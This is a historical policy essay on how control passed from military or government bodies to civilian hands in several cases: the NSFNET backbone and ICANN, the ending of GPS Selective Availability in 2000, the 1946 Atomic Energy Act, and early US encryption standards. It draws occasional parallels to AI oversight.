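The foundation moved its paying customers to commercial carriers by giving regional networks grants to buy connections. A regional network could use its grant to buy service from a commercial carrier only if that carrier connected to all three priority access points. The grant shrank each year after the first and ended within four years, and the region's members then had to cover the whole cost. The foundation offered nothing to the commercial carriers because it expected them to recover their costs from users.

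In 1994 the foundation chose Sprint to run the access point in New York, MFS Datanet the one in Washington, and Bellcore, with local telephone companies, the ones in Chicago and California. It chose MCI to run the research network, and Merit and an institute at the University of Southern California to serve as the routing arbiter. The regional networks were supposed to leave the old backbone by October 1994, but none met the deadline. The foundation extended Merit's agreement to keep the backbone running while they moved, then switched it off in April 1995. In August 1996 it announced that it would stop sponsoring the access points.

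### Did the foundation favour its contractor?

The foundation's Inspector General reviewed the programme at Congress's request and reported in 1993. Kesan and Shah draw heavily on that review. The inspectors concluded that the foundation should have announced the permission it gave ANS. They found no record of the reasons for the decision and no sign that anyone had reviewed it, so they had to reconstruct it from interviews two years later. But they did not think commercial use was a mistake, and they judged the foundation's general conduct consistent with its mandate. The foundation accepted their conclusions.

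Kesan and Shah go further and call the arrangement a "backroom deal". They argue that the foundation should have taken bids for the right to sell access, since other carriers already existed and more than thirty firms commented on the 1992 draft. They also note that when ANS was created, its only customer was the government, which paid it $9.3 million. In effect, federal money supported a competitor to private firms.

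The date on Wolff's letter makes the charge of secrecy hard to rebut. The harm to competition is less certain. Kesan and Shah say that ANS held rivals back for almost four years, but they count up to February 1994, when ANS formally joined CIX. ANS had been exchanging traffic there since June 1992, well under a year after the late 1991 request.

Their complaint about the final design may be more serious. The foundation made connection to the access points a condition of its regional grants, but it set no general terms on which carriers had to accept each other's traffic. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that Kapor led, had asked for such terms in its comments on the draft. By 2001, according to Kesan and Shah, a few large carriers dominated the business and could refuse to connect with newcomers.

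The foundation's account, which Wolff and others gave to Frazer, is that commercial use was coming anyway. Wolff feared that without coordination it would arrive haphazardly and leave universities sidelined on a separate network. He compared NSFNET to the campus computing centres that the foundation funded in the 1960s and 1970s until universities could buy the same services. Elise Gerich, a Merit engineer, added that the foundation's money alone would have bought a network with fewer backup links. Doug Van Houweling, Merit's chairman, conceded that the partners should have explained themselves better.

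Frazer wrote for Merit, so her history gives the contractors' view at length and their rivals' view briefly. Abbate reports another explanation for the design in a footnote that Kesan and Shah discuss. One of her interviewees, Robert Morris, thought the foundation's managers had probably copied the telephone industry, with its local and long-distance companies. That would explain, without any favour to ANS, why the structure suited big telephone companies, though Morris was only guessing. In any case, the redesign, which the foundation did put out for public comment, removed much of the advantage that the private letter had given ANS.

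### Names and numbers: a slower transfer

Like the backbone, the domain name system was a central part of the internet. It is a hierarchy of directories that computers use to find addresses, such as that of a university's website. At the top is a single data file, the root, and Froomkin (2000) argues that whoever controls it has a singular power over the network. The Defense Department paid for the early record-keeping, most of which Jon Postel, a researcher at the University of Southern California, did himself. In the 1990s the foundation paid a company, Network Solutions, to register civilian names. Kesan and Shah argue that with this contract the government again let an incumbent keep a monopoly, as it had with ANS. A buyer paid $3.9 million for Network Solutions in 1995, and its market value later reached $21 billion.

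In 1998 the Commerce Department published a policy statement, known as the White Paper, that called for a private non-profit body to take over. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) was founded that year and soon began to manage the root and the allocation of addresses under a Commerce contract. The department still had to approve changes to the root file. In the White Paper, it had expected government oversight to end by September 2000, but that oversight lasted until 2016.

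The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration announced in March 2014 that it was ready to let go. Edward Snowden's disclosures about NSA surveillance had by then damaged foreign trust in American control of the internet, and many observers connected the two. ICANN was to organise a proposal from the internet's users, companies and engineers, which had to have broad support and meet these conditions:

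- support and strengthen the "multistakeholder" model, in which companies, engineers, civil society and governments make policy together;
- maintain the security, stability and resilience of the domain name system;
- meet the needs and expectations of the customers and partners who relied on the service around the world;
- keep the internet open.

The department also said it would reject any plan to replace it with a government or an intergovernmental body. This addressed a fear in Congress that Russia or China might gain influence through the United Nations.

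Many Republicans were still opposed, and Congress barred the department from spending money on the change, which helped to delay it past the contract's first expiry date in September 2015. Kehl (2015) told a House committee that the transfer was the logical end of what the government had begun in 1998, and warned that the DOTCOM Act, a bill to have Congress review the plan first, could make the government's aims harder to achieve. In 2016 the department found that the final proposal met its conditions. The proposal replaced government oversight by giving the organised internet community new powers over ICANN, including the power to remove its board. Four states sued to stop the handover, but a federal judge in Texas denied their request, and the contract lapsed on 1 October 2016.

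### Why the Defense Department could let go

The Defense Department gave up little that it still needed. Its operational traffic had moved to MILNET seven years before the ARPANET closed and twelve years before commercial carriers took over the civilian backbone. The department still controls part of the internet's naming system, including addresses that end in .mil. Military bodies also operate two of the thirteen named root servers, which supply the root file to computers around the world.

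The foundation was well placed to serve as an intermediary between the military and the market. It had no operational mission to protect, and it could pay universities to join a network long before they would have paid a company to connect them. It was also willing to end its own role. Wolff told Frazer that an agency with a limited budget must end old things to start new ones, even though some people get hurt.

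The National Science Foundation needed to know whether the commercial carriers could deliver data reliably, and their customers would notice if they could not. Nobody had to establish whether the network was too dangerous to release. In the same decade, the NSA resisted freer exports of encryption because strong codes threatened its ability to read foreign messages. The intelligence agencies raised no comparable objection to the transfer of the backbone, and the foundation gave security little attention when it redesigned the network. Kesan and Shah consider this a missed chance, because it was the government's last opportunity to build protection for privacy and electronic commerce into the structure of the internet before private firms owned it.

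## Why did the United States stop degrading civilian GPS in 2000?

In May 2000 the Defense Department stopped adding deliberate error to the civilian GPS signal, a practice called Selective Availability, but it kept the satellites. It had been able to give up the ARPANET because it had already moved its own traffic to another network, whereas its forces relied on GPS and had no replacement. The officials who announced the change said the date had depended on the Pentagon proving that it could block GPS in a chosen region. Other accounts give more weight to the market for civilian receivers, or to the engineers who had found ways around the added error.

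### How a receiver finds its position

A GPS satellite broadcasts a coded radio signal that includes the time and details of its own orbit. A receiver generates the same code and shifts its copy in time until the two match. The shift is the signal's travel time, and multiplying it by the speed of light gives the distance to the satellite, called the range. The satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, so the signal takes roughly a fifteenth of a second to reach the ground. Three ranges would fix a position if the receiver's clock were perfect, but the clock is a cheap one, so the receiver uses a fourth satellite to work out the clock's error.

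Light travels about 0.3 metres in a nanosecond, a billionth of a second, so a satellite clock error of just 100 nanoseconds makes the measured distance to the satellite wrong by about 30 metres.

GPS satellites send a civilian code and an encrypted military one. The civilian code repeats every millisecond, so a receiver can quickly try all thousand or so possible alignments. The military code takes a week to repeat. *GPS and the Limits of Control* (Porteous and Kaplan, 2026) puts the number of possible alignments at about 6 trillion, too many to search blindly. In the 1990s military receivers therefore locked on to the civilian code first and used it to find their place in the military one. This made it risky for American forces to jam the civilian code near their own troops.

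### What Selective Availability added

The designers of GPS expected the civilian code to be accurate to about 100 metres and the military code to about 10. Tests of the first satellites showed a much smaller gap. According to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), a study ordered by Congress, a Joint Chiefs of Staff report in the late 1970s recommended limiting civilian accuracy to between 300 and 500 metres. The Pentagon set the limit at 500 metres, lowered it to 100 in June 1983, and began enforcing it on 25 March 1990, when enough of the newer satellites could do so.

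Selective Availability made the satellites' clocks run slightly fast or slow in a pattern that looked random ("dither") and made the satellites broadcast slightly false orbits ("epsilon"). Military receivers held cryptographic keys that let them remove both errors.

The table gives the horizontal accuracy figures that the National Research Council and RAND, a policy research organisation, reported in 1995. The official specifications describe a circle that should contain about 95 per cent of readings.

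| Signal | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Civilian, with Selective Availability | 100 metres |
| Civilian, without it | 20 to 30 metres by specification, and as good as about 5 metres in practice |
| Military | 21 or 22 metres by specification |
| Civilian, with corrections from a nearby station | Under 10 metres, and close to 1 metre from the better services |

A civilian who bought a correction service could therefore do better than the military's official figure, even while the Pentagon was degrading the signal.

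### How corrections removed the error

A correction service uses a receiver at a precisely surveyed point. Suppose a satellite's clock is 100 nanoseconds slow. The station calculates from its known position that the satellite is 21,000,000 metres away, but its receiver measures 21,000,030 metres. It then broadcasts a correction of minus 30 metres for that satellite. A ship a few kilometres away measures almost the same error, so applying the correction recovers most of the lost accuracy. This works without the Pentagon's keys, whatever the cause of the clock error.

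A false orbit produces different range errors in different places, so the station's correction for it becomes less accurate as the ship moves away. The correction also goes out of date as the clock error changes. Under Selective Availability, the range error could accelerate by about 0.004 metres per second squared. The National Research Council calculated that a station therefore had to send a new correction every 10 seconds to keep the error below 0.2 metres (0.2 = ½ × 0.004 × t², so t = 10). Without Selective Availability, only the natural drift of the satellite's atomic clock remained, and a correction stayed within the same limit for about 22 minutes. The restriction thus forced stations to send corrections more often, but it did not prevent them from correcting the error.

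### The airliner and the Gulf War

In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. Two weeks later the White House (1983) offered GPS to civilian aircraft once the system became operational, which it expected in 1988. The Pentagon had already announced a civilian service with 100-metre accuracy in June, though popular histories often treat the White House offer as the moment the military opened GPS to the public. President Reagan publicly committed to the Pentagon's plan but did not mention accuracy.

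The Pentagon switched off the restriction for the Gulf War of 1991, its first large test, because troops were using commercial receivers that could not remove the deliberate errors. The Army had only about 500 demonstration receivers when the deployment began, according to the U.S. Army's *GPS Goes to War*. By the ground attack, only 3,000 of the 40,000 vehicles in its VII Corps had a GPS unit. The Defense Department bought more than 10,000 receivers from commercial manufacturers, and some soldiers bought their own. The government's *GPS SA Event Talking Points* (2000) dates the suspension from September 1990 to 1 July 1991. The Pentagon suspended the restriction again during the first operations in Haiti, for the same reason.

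Porteous and Kaplan describe soldiers taping receivers to their vehicles, and argue that the Pentagon was degrading equipment its own troops depended on. That was true in peacetime, but the suspension spared the troops most of the harm during the fighting. A stronger criticism of Selective Availability is that the Pentagon had built it to deny accuracy to an enemy in wartime, but could not use it in either operation because it had not bought enough military receivers.

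### Two studies in 1995

The Pentagon argued that the restriction should stay in peacetime because an enemy would use the easiest method available. Without Selective Availability, the civilian signal would be nearly as good as the military one, and anyone with a cheap receiver could use it. Correcting the degraded signal took more skill and equipment, and American forces could find and jam or destroy the stations that sent the corrections.

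The National Research Council rejected most of this. Its committee said a correction station was small, took less than an hour to install, and could transmit in short, weak bursts that would be hard to detect. Anyone able to build a GPS-guided weapon could set one up. Russia's satellite navigation system, GLONASS, also offered an undegraded signal. The committee advised the Pentagon to jam the civilian frequency over the battlefield instead, which would also block corrected signals. American forces would first need receivers that could lock directly on to the military code. The committee thought the military could learn to operate with the civilian frequency jammed in under three years. It recommended setting the deliberate error to zero immediately and removing the feature after three years. Until then, the president and defence secretary would be able to restore the error.

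RAND's study, commissioned by the White House science office, tried to measure what the restriction prevented. Pace, Frost and colleagues (1995), in *The Global Positioning System*, modelled several weapons that a hostile country might guide by GPS:

- For Scud-type ballistic missiles, GPS could improve accuracy by 20 to 25 per cent, but Selective Availability made little difference because other errors were far larger.
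- A more advanced missile with a range of 600 kilometres would land within 600 metres of its target half the time without GPS. With the degraded signal that distance fell to about 215 metres, and with the full civilian signal to about 160.
- A cruise missile with an ordinary warhead had a low chance of destroying a single lightly built target using the degraded signal, and a high chance using the full one, provided the attacker knew exactly where the target was.
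- Against airfields, ports and other large targets, or with chemical, biological or nuclear warheads, the degraded signal was already good enough.

On these figures, Selective Availability mainly protected small fixed targets from conventional cruise missiles, and only if the attacker had no correction station.

Even so, RAND did not recommend turning off the restriction at once. It advised the government to keep it as an option until officials had consulted other countries and demonstrated ways of countering hostile use. The National Research Council agreed fairly closely with RAND about the technology, including that existing countermeasures were inadequate, but was willing to drop the restriction before the military had better ones.

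The National Research Council and Pace and colleagues also disagreed about the market. The Council relied on Dyment (1995), *Appendix E Report From Mr. Michael Dyment, Booz Allen & Hamilton*, a consultancy forecast of sales of GPS products and services. It forecast North American sales over about ten years of $64 billion without the restriction and $42 billion with it, a difference of roughly $2 billion a year. Pace and colleagues doubted that anyone could predict the net effect. They thought falling prices drove sales much more than accuracy did, and noted that firms selling corrections profited from the restriction. Companies told them they worried most about not knowing what the government would do next.

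### The directive of 1996

Congress put pressure on the Pentagon through a defence bill. A section in the *Defense Authorization Conference Report* barred the Defense Secretary from degrading the civilian signal after 1 May 1996 without first giving Congress a plan. The plan had to include ways to deny GPS to hostile forces without hindering American and civilian users, receivers that could resist jamming, and a date for each. Because the ban would lapse as soon as the plan arrived, the section required the Pentagon to work on a replacement but not to end the restriction.

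President Clinton signed the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive NSTC-6* (1996) on 28 March. Under the directive, the government would continue to provide the basic civilian signal free of charge. It intended to end Selective Availability, the deliberate degrading of that signal, within a decade, while giving the armed forces "adequate time and resources" to prepare. The Defense Department was to develop ways to counter hostile use of GPS without unduly disrupting civilian service. From 2000, the president would decide each year whether to keep Selective Availability, after a recommendation from the Defense Secretary in cooperation with the Transportation Secretary and the head of the CIA.

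The directive set an end date, which RAND had not proposed, and adopted RAND's condition that countermeasures come first. The end date gave companies some of the certainty they had asked for, since a firm designing a receiver in 1996 knew the restriction would probably be gone by 2006.

The directive also created the GPS Executive Board, which the Defense and Transportation Departments chaired jointly. According to the White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996), the board would manage GPS and the government's correction systems within the president's overall guidance and consult industry and foreign governments. The Transportation Department became the lead agency for civil uses, while the Defense Department continued to buy, run and maintain the satellites.

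### Two departments working against each other

By then the Transportation Department was paying to correct GPS errors. In 1995 its Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) awarded a $475 million contract for the Wide Area Augmentation System. Reference stations around the country would measure errors in GPS signals, master stations would calculate corrections, and satellites in fixed positions above the equator would broadcast them to aircraft. The Coast Guard was building a similar service for ships. Porteous and Kaplan present the FAA contract as one department paying to reverse errors that another was deliberately adding.

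Ending the restriction on civilian GPS could not have saved the government the whole $475 million. The National Research Council found that the FAA would still need a correction system, because the basic signal was not reliable enough for aviation and did not promptly warn pilots of faults. Officials said much the same when the restriction ended, and they kept building the system.

### The decision of 1 May 2000

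The White House's *Press Briefing* (2000) describes how the Pentagon came to recommend ending Selective Availability, the deliberate error in civilian GPS. In December 1998 Arthur Money, the assistant secretary of defense responsible for communications and intelligence, asked the Joint Staff to plan for its end. Working groups that included the four armed services, the CIA and the NSA spent 14 months on the task. Their report reached Money on 17 February 2000 and recommended setting the error to zero. Shortly before that, a final test had convinced the Pentagon that it could deny GPS signals in a limited area.

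In March, Money took the recommendation to the GPS Executive Board, which he co-chaired with Gene Conti of the Transportation Department. The intelligence agencies' senior analysts agreed that better civilian accuracy would do little harm. Clinton approved the change on Friday 28 April, and the Air Force removed the error at midnight Greenwich time on the following Monday. The change needed only new commands to the satellites and came six years before the deadline.

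Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, justified the change by its benefits to transport safety, science and commerce. He said it was safe because of threat assessments and the new ability to deny signals regionally. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000), reported more than 4 million users and projected that the market for GPS applications would double from $8 billion within three years.

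Reporters at the briefing suspected other motives. An international radio conference, where American negotiators would need support, would open a week later. Other countries were considering rival systems, and Clinton had less than a year left in office. Money denied that the conference had set the timing. Asked about the administration's approaching end, he repeated that the United States had only been waiting for a proven way to counter an adversary's use of GPS. James Baker, who headed the government's ocean and weather agency, said foreign systems had not driven the decision. The conference may still have contributed, and Money admitted the change would be welcome there, but the Pentagon had started its review almost 17 months earlier.

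### Commerce, workarounds or jamming?

The military's ability to deny GPS signals locally best explains why the United States stopped degrading civilian GPS in 2000. Congress had asked for this capability, RAND had recommended waiting for it, and the 1996 directive had made military preparation a condition. In 1995, the National Research Council had found the available countermeasures inadequate. Clinton approved the change about ten weeks after the Joint Staff reported that the Pentagon was ready. The main weakness of this evidence is that much of it comes from the Pentagon, which had an interest in presenting the decision as its own. The Pentagon's Arthur Money refused to describe the method or the size of the area it could cover, so outsiders had to take his word that it worked.

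Correction services already covered the United States and most populated parts of the world in 1995, five years before the restriction ended, so they cannot explain why it ended in 2000. They do explain why the Pentagon lost so little by ending it. They also affected what the Pentagon needed to replace the restriction, since a jammer blocks the corrected signal along with the ordinary one.

Commercial pressure helps explain why the president promised to end the restriction. Private investment was one of the 1996 directive's stated goals. *A Policy Direction for the Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), a short version of the RAND study, put the civilian market at already about three times the size of the military one. Yet that market had grown quickly under Selective Availability, and RAND ranked commercial interests below security and public safety. Foreign distrust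 may have mattered as much as commercial pressure. Lopez reported that a joint report by the National Research Council and the National Academy of Public Administration found that the restriction made foreign governments doubt that GPS would remain available to everyone.

Porteous and Kaplan, who wrote with AI regulation in mind, attribute all of these to one cause, the speed of American innovation. In their view, companies, civilian engineers and the military all improved GPS faster than policy could follow. This explanation fits the rapid growth of corrections and the Pentagon's being ready six years before the deadline, but it does not explain why a restriction that engineers could already defeat stayed in place until the Pentagon had finished its tests. "Innovation" also covers so much, from hikers' receivers to military jamming, that almost any outcome would seem to confirm the explanation.

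Porteous and Kaplan conclude that the Pentagon used civilian demand to win support for its own modernisation. By their account, defence spending was flat or falling in the 1990s, and the Pentagon wanted money for a new military signal, M-Code. M-Code places its power on either side of the civilian frequency, so American forces can jam the civilian signal without losing their own. In 1997 the Transportation Department agreed to fund a second civilian signal while the Defense Department looked into an improved military one. The existing civilian code would not appear on the second frequency until the new military capability was working.

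In the agreement, the two departments traded civilian improvements for military ones. But the terms that Porteous and Kaplan quote concern the second signal and do not mention Selective Availability. The Pentagon also agreed to end the restriction before it had M-Code. In May 2000, the satellites that would carry the new features were still in production or awaiting launch. The bargain probably made the Pentagon more willing to accept the 1996 deadline, but it does not explain why the restriction ended in 2000.

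### What moved and what stayed

The Defense Department continued to operate the satellites and pay most of the cost of GPS, about $500 million a year in 2000, while the Transportation Department spent $100 million to $120 million on its correction systems. Pace and colleagues had considered moving GPS to a civilian agency or an international body and found no compelling case for either. They thought a private operator was not feasible because anyone with a receiver could use the signal without paying. Companies could sell receivers and corrections at a profit, as carriers could sell internet connections, but they had no similar way to fund the satellites.

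Control of GPS policy moved partway to civilian agencies. A civilian department co-chaired the GPS Executive Board, which managed a military system. But the Defense Department did the analysis on Selective Availability and made the recommendation, which the board saw about two months before the announcement. The president made the final decision. *U.S. Space-Based Positioning, Navigation, and Timing Policy* (2004) replaced the directive, and a new committee replaced the board.

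Conti said in 2000 that the government had no plans to restore the error, but the Air Force later intended to build the ability to add it into its next generation of satellites, GPS III. An advisory board warned that this would make other countries distrust GPS, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ditch Selective Degradation*. The Defense Department itself recommended the 2007 decision to leave the feature out, according to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2007). By then Europe had begun work on its own system, Galileo. The National Research Council had hoped that ending the restriction earlier might prevent that.

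## Why did atomic energy go to a civilian commission in 1947?

At midnight on 31 December 1946, the Army transferred the weapons, factories, laboratories and files of the Manhattan Engineer District, which had built the atomic bomb under General Leslie Groves, to an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians. The Army kept very little of its wartime bomb project, whereas the Air Force kept the GPS satellites when it stopped degrading the civilian signal. Congress had argued over the transfer for almost a year. Both of the main bills would have created a commission, so the dispute was mostly about whether soldiers could run it.

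### Two bills

The War Department drafted the first bill, known as May-Johnson, according to the Nuclear Museum. President Truman urged Congress on 3 October 1945 to pass it quickly. The bill proposed a part-time board with a full-time administrator and deputy, and serving officers could have filled any of these posts, according to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978). Groves testified for the bill, as did Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the civilians who had directed much of the country's wartime science. They argued that the commission needed sweeping powers because only government control could prevent misuse of atomic energy, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

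Many of the project's scientists, especially in Chicago and at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, disagreed. They had accepted Army secrecy as a wartime measure and wanted to exchange results freely again. The Chicago group recruited a law professor, Edward Levi, to criticise the bill, and scientists wrote to Congress and spoke to the press. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that some talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a confrontation, and that the House Military Affairs Committee had begun to overhaul the bill after receiving a large number of protests.

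The scientists disagreed about the bill. Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and (with some misgivings) Robert Oppenheimer thought it acceptable. It allowed military officers to run the commission but did not require it, so critics who feared military rule were worried about how a president might use the law.

Truman withdrew his support late in 1945. On 20 December Brien McMahon, a Connecticut senator and chair of a new special committee on atomic energy, introduced a substitute bill that would create a full-time civilian commission. Groves thought the bill's security provisions were weak and wanted more military officers involved. He also argued that part-time posts would attract more eminent people, and he opposed giving civilians custody of the weapons, as Atomic Archive recounts.

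Truman sided with McMahon in a letter of 1 February 1946 (Truman Library, 1946). He wanted commissioners to be "exclusively" civilians, though former officers could serve. He also wanted the government to be the only owner and producer of fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction.

### The military's place in the act

That month Canada disclosed a Soviet spy ring that had obtained atomic information, and the news helped those who wanted a stronger military role. The senators had already agreed that the country should keep its atomic secret, even though scientists told them there was no secret to guard. According to TIME's *The Congress*, the remaining question was whether civilians or soldiers should guard it.

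Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican senator from Michigan, proposed a military committee that could involve itself in anything it thought relevant to defence. After more protest, he limited it to military applications of atomic energy. He wanted no "single closed door" between the commission and the committee. The narrower version became part of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (U.S. Congress, 1946), which Truman signed on 1 August.

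The military lost the power to run the programme but kept the right to be informed about it and a route of appeal. The commission had to consult the Military Liaison Committee and keep it fully informed about the manufacture, use and storage of bombs, and the committee decided which matters counted as military. The committee had no vote on the commission's decisions, but it could take objections to the Secretaries of War and the Navy, either of whom could take the dispute to the president. The director of the commission's Division of Military Application also had to be a member of the armed forces.

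### The handover

Truman named the commissioners on 26 October 1946, with David Lilienthal, who had run the government's power dams in the Tennessee Valley, as chairman. In November they spent two weeks touring the Army's sites with Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the engineer in charge of the Manhattan District.

*Executive Order 9816* (Truman Library) transferred all atomic weapons and parts, fissionable material, plants, patents, contracts and technical information to the commission. If the Secretary of War wanted to keep a particular item, he had to ask the commission, and the president settled any disagreement. The Manhattan Engineer District's civilian employees also moved to the commission, and its officers stayed on loan. Because the commission acquired people who already understood the technology, it did not need years to build up expertise.

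The commission also acquired a programme in poor condition. By early 1947 little more than remnants of the wartime organisation was left, according to the Department of Energy, whose account draws on Hewlett and Anderson's official history, *The New World, 1939-1946* (1962).

### What civilian control meant

The 1946 act replaced an Army monopoly with a civilian one. The commission owned every plant that could make enough fissionable material for a bomb in a reasonable time, and all the fissionable material in the country, including any that private laboratories produced. It could lend material to researchers and hospitals, but never enough for a weapon. Nobody could patent an invention useful only for atomic weapons or for making fissionable material, and the act revoked existing patents of that kind, with compensation.

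The act also created a category of secrets called "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power. Such data stayed in the category unless the commission decided that publishing it would do no harm. Information is usually open until an official classifies it, but restricted data was secret from the moment someone thought of it, and lawyers later called it "born secret". Read literally, the definition could cover a private citizen's own calculations.

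The government tested that reading in 1979, when it obtained an injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb using unclassified sources. It dropped the case after others published similar information, so no higher court ruled on whether the law could apply that broadly.

Under the act, someone who passed on restricted data in order to harm the United States could be executed if a jury recommended it. The FBI had to investigate all the commission's employees, and anyone at a contractor who needed access to the data. A history of classification hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, a group that grew out of the scientists' campaign for civilian control, concludes that the act continued the Manhattan Project's rigid controls. Many of those scientists had wanted civilian control to bring more openness.

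The commission also used secrecy to protect its reputation. In April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood, an Army engineer on its staff, told the Oak Ridge office to keep secret any document about radiation experiments on people that might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. His being a soldier may have mattered, but he was writing for a civilian agency and gave reasons that had nothing to do with defence. *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* describes a later attempt to suppress unclassified information suggesting that fallout was somewhat more dangerous than people believed. James Ramey, who wrote it, had directed the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress had set up under the 1946 act to watch the commission.

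### How the armed forces regained the bombs

The armed services almost immediately wanted the weapons back. In November 1947 the chairman of the Military Liaison Committee, General Brereton, wrote to Lilienthal that the services needed custody of finished bombs to be ready to use them. Lilienthal replied that only the president could change the arrangement. The services also argued that they could not rely on weapons they had no experience storing or maintaining, but this argument did not much impress Lilienthal.

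Norris Bradbury, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, argued that the commission should keep the bombs because they were complicated and needed constant inspection, which also showed designers how to improve them. At a meeting in New Mexico in May 1948, Nichols, by then a general, replied for the services that the men who would use a weapon in battle had to have handled, assembled and repaired it beforehand. The commission was withholding custody partly because the military lacked experience that it could best gain by having custody. Donald Carpenter, the civilian who had replaced Brereton, proposed that the military hold the bombs while the commission kept access to inspect them. Truman turned down a transfer that July.

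The Korean War changed Truman's mind about keeping atomic weapons in civilian hands. In August 1950 he allowed some non-nuclear parts to go to bases in Britain, according to a 1961 White House paper attached to the *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*. On 6 April 1951 he told Gordon Dean, the commission's new chairman, that the Air Force would receive complete bombs, because Chinese and Soviet forces were massing near Korea. Truman released nine bombs and the commission kept the rest, so a history from the Y-12 National Security Complex, the weapons plant at Oak Ridge, overstates the change when it says this put the military back in control of the weapons.

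President Eisenhower went much further. He agreed that all weapons would pass to the Defense Department automatically in a defence emergency, and by 1959 the department had full control of every weapon stationed away from the central stockpile, according to the nuclear history blog Restricted Data. It received the remaining finished weapons in 1967. By then, according to the Department of Defense history, the stockpile had grown from a few bombs at a few American sites to thousands at hundreds of locations around the world. Civilian custodians might have delayed a response at any of them. The services had also trained their own technicians, which answered much of Bradbury's objection.

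None of this required a new law, because the 1946 act let the president direct the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces whenever he thought it necessary for defence. Custody could therefore move a few bombs at a time, while the plants and laboratories stayed in civilian hands. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that the military still needed the president's authority, given directly or delegated in advance, to use the weapons it held.

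### Private reactors and the split of 1974

The commission lost its civilian monopoly as Congress opened the field to private firms. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 (U.S. Congress, 1954), passed on Eisenhower's recommendation, let firms build and own reactors under licence. It also set up construction permits, public hearings and court review. Firms had to use government-owned fuel until 1964, when Congress let them own that too.

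The law came before the nuclear power industry. The first full-scale American nuclear power station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957, and the commission owned its reactor. Insurers would not cover the cost of a serious accident, so that year Congress capped the companies' liability and promised public money for damages beyond what private insurance would pay.

The commission now had to encourage companies to build reactors and decide whether those reactors were safe. This dual role drew limited attention while there were few reactors. By the early 1970s utilities were ordering dozens, and critics argued that the commission went easy on an industry it was trying to create. In 1971 a federal appeals court found that the commission had applied a new environmental law far too narrowly when it licensed reactors.

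Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over research, reactor development and weapons production, and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. One motive for the split was the conflict of interest between regulating nuclear power and developing it. Another was the oil crisis, which led the White House to want a single agency to develop every kind of energy. Moving atomic energy from military to civilian control could not have resolved the conflict of interest, because the same civilian agency did both jobs. A similar conflict arises in the debate over who should oversee AI.

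The table shows how far the Army's original responsibilities had spread by the time the 1974 act took effect.

| Function | 1946 | 1947 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing and making weapons | Army | Commission | Energy Research and Development Administration |
| Holding finished weapons | Army | Commission | Armed forces |
| Licensing civilian reactors | No such industry | Commission, though none yet existed to license | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
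| Deciding what stays secret | Army | Commission | Mainly the Energy Research and Development Administration, with the Defense Department for the military use of weapons |

### A transfer without an industry or an inspection treaty

The commission took control of atomic energy ten years before the Shippingport nuclear power plant opened. The 1946 act included a licensing procedure for an industry that did not yet exist. Once a civilian use became practical, the commission had to report on it to the president, who would pass the report to Congress, and wait 90 days before issuing licences. Atomic energy therefore did not need to be commercially mature to move from military to civilian control. Commercial maturity matters more when a government wants to stop paying for a technology, as the National Science Foundation did with its internet backbone.

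There was also no international inspection. In June 1946 the United States had proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control dangerous atomic activities and inspect the rest. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. When a UN commission voted on the plan in late December, the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not succeed without Soviet consent. That same week, Truman signed the order transferring the American atomic program to the civilian commission.

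He had instead argued, in his letter to McMahon, that a civilian commission would make an international agreement easier to reach and would be ready to carry out its inspections. The lack of an agreement did limit the commission's exchange of information. The 1946 act barred it from sharing information on industrial uses with any other country until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. This shut out even Britain, whose scientists had worked on the bomb.

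The Atomic Energy Commission could manage without inspectors abroad largely because it had a monopoly at home. It owned the nuclear material and the plants that made it, and private production was a crime, so it had little need to inspect anyone else's plants. It also took over when no other country had the bomb. The Soviet Union first tested one in August 1949, five years before Congress let private firms own reactors.

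## How did authority over encryption move between the NSA and civilian agencies?

Encryption scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Presidents and Congress changed the formal authority over it several times between 1984 and 2000, but the changes often made less difference than their sponsors intended because NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, still needed the NSA's experts. NIST set the public standards, while most of the government's cryptographers worked for the NSA, which also had to break foreign codes. The Atomic Energy Commission, by contrast, gained the people who understood the bomb when it took over the Army's project. American oversight of frontier AI is now split much as oversight of encryption was.

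### The Data Encryption Standard

In May 1973 NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, asked for proposals for a method of encrypting unclassified data. It asked the NSA to judge the entries, and the NSA found none suitable. After another call in 1974, IBM submitted a method at the NSA's suggestion. IBM then shortened the key on the NSA's advice and kept some of its design criteria secret at the NSA's request, according to GAO's *Communications Privacy* (1993), a report by Congress's auditors. NIST adopted the method in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

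Critics suspected that DES had a trapdoor, a hidden way to read messages without the key. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University also argued that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day by trying every possible one. Staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee investigated and concluded in 1978 that the NSA had acted properly and that the key was more than long enough for commercial use.

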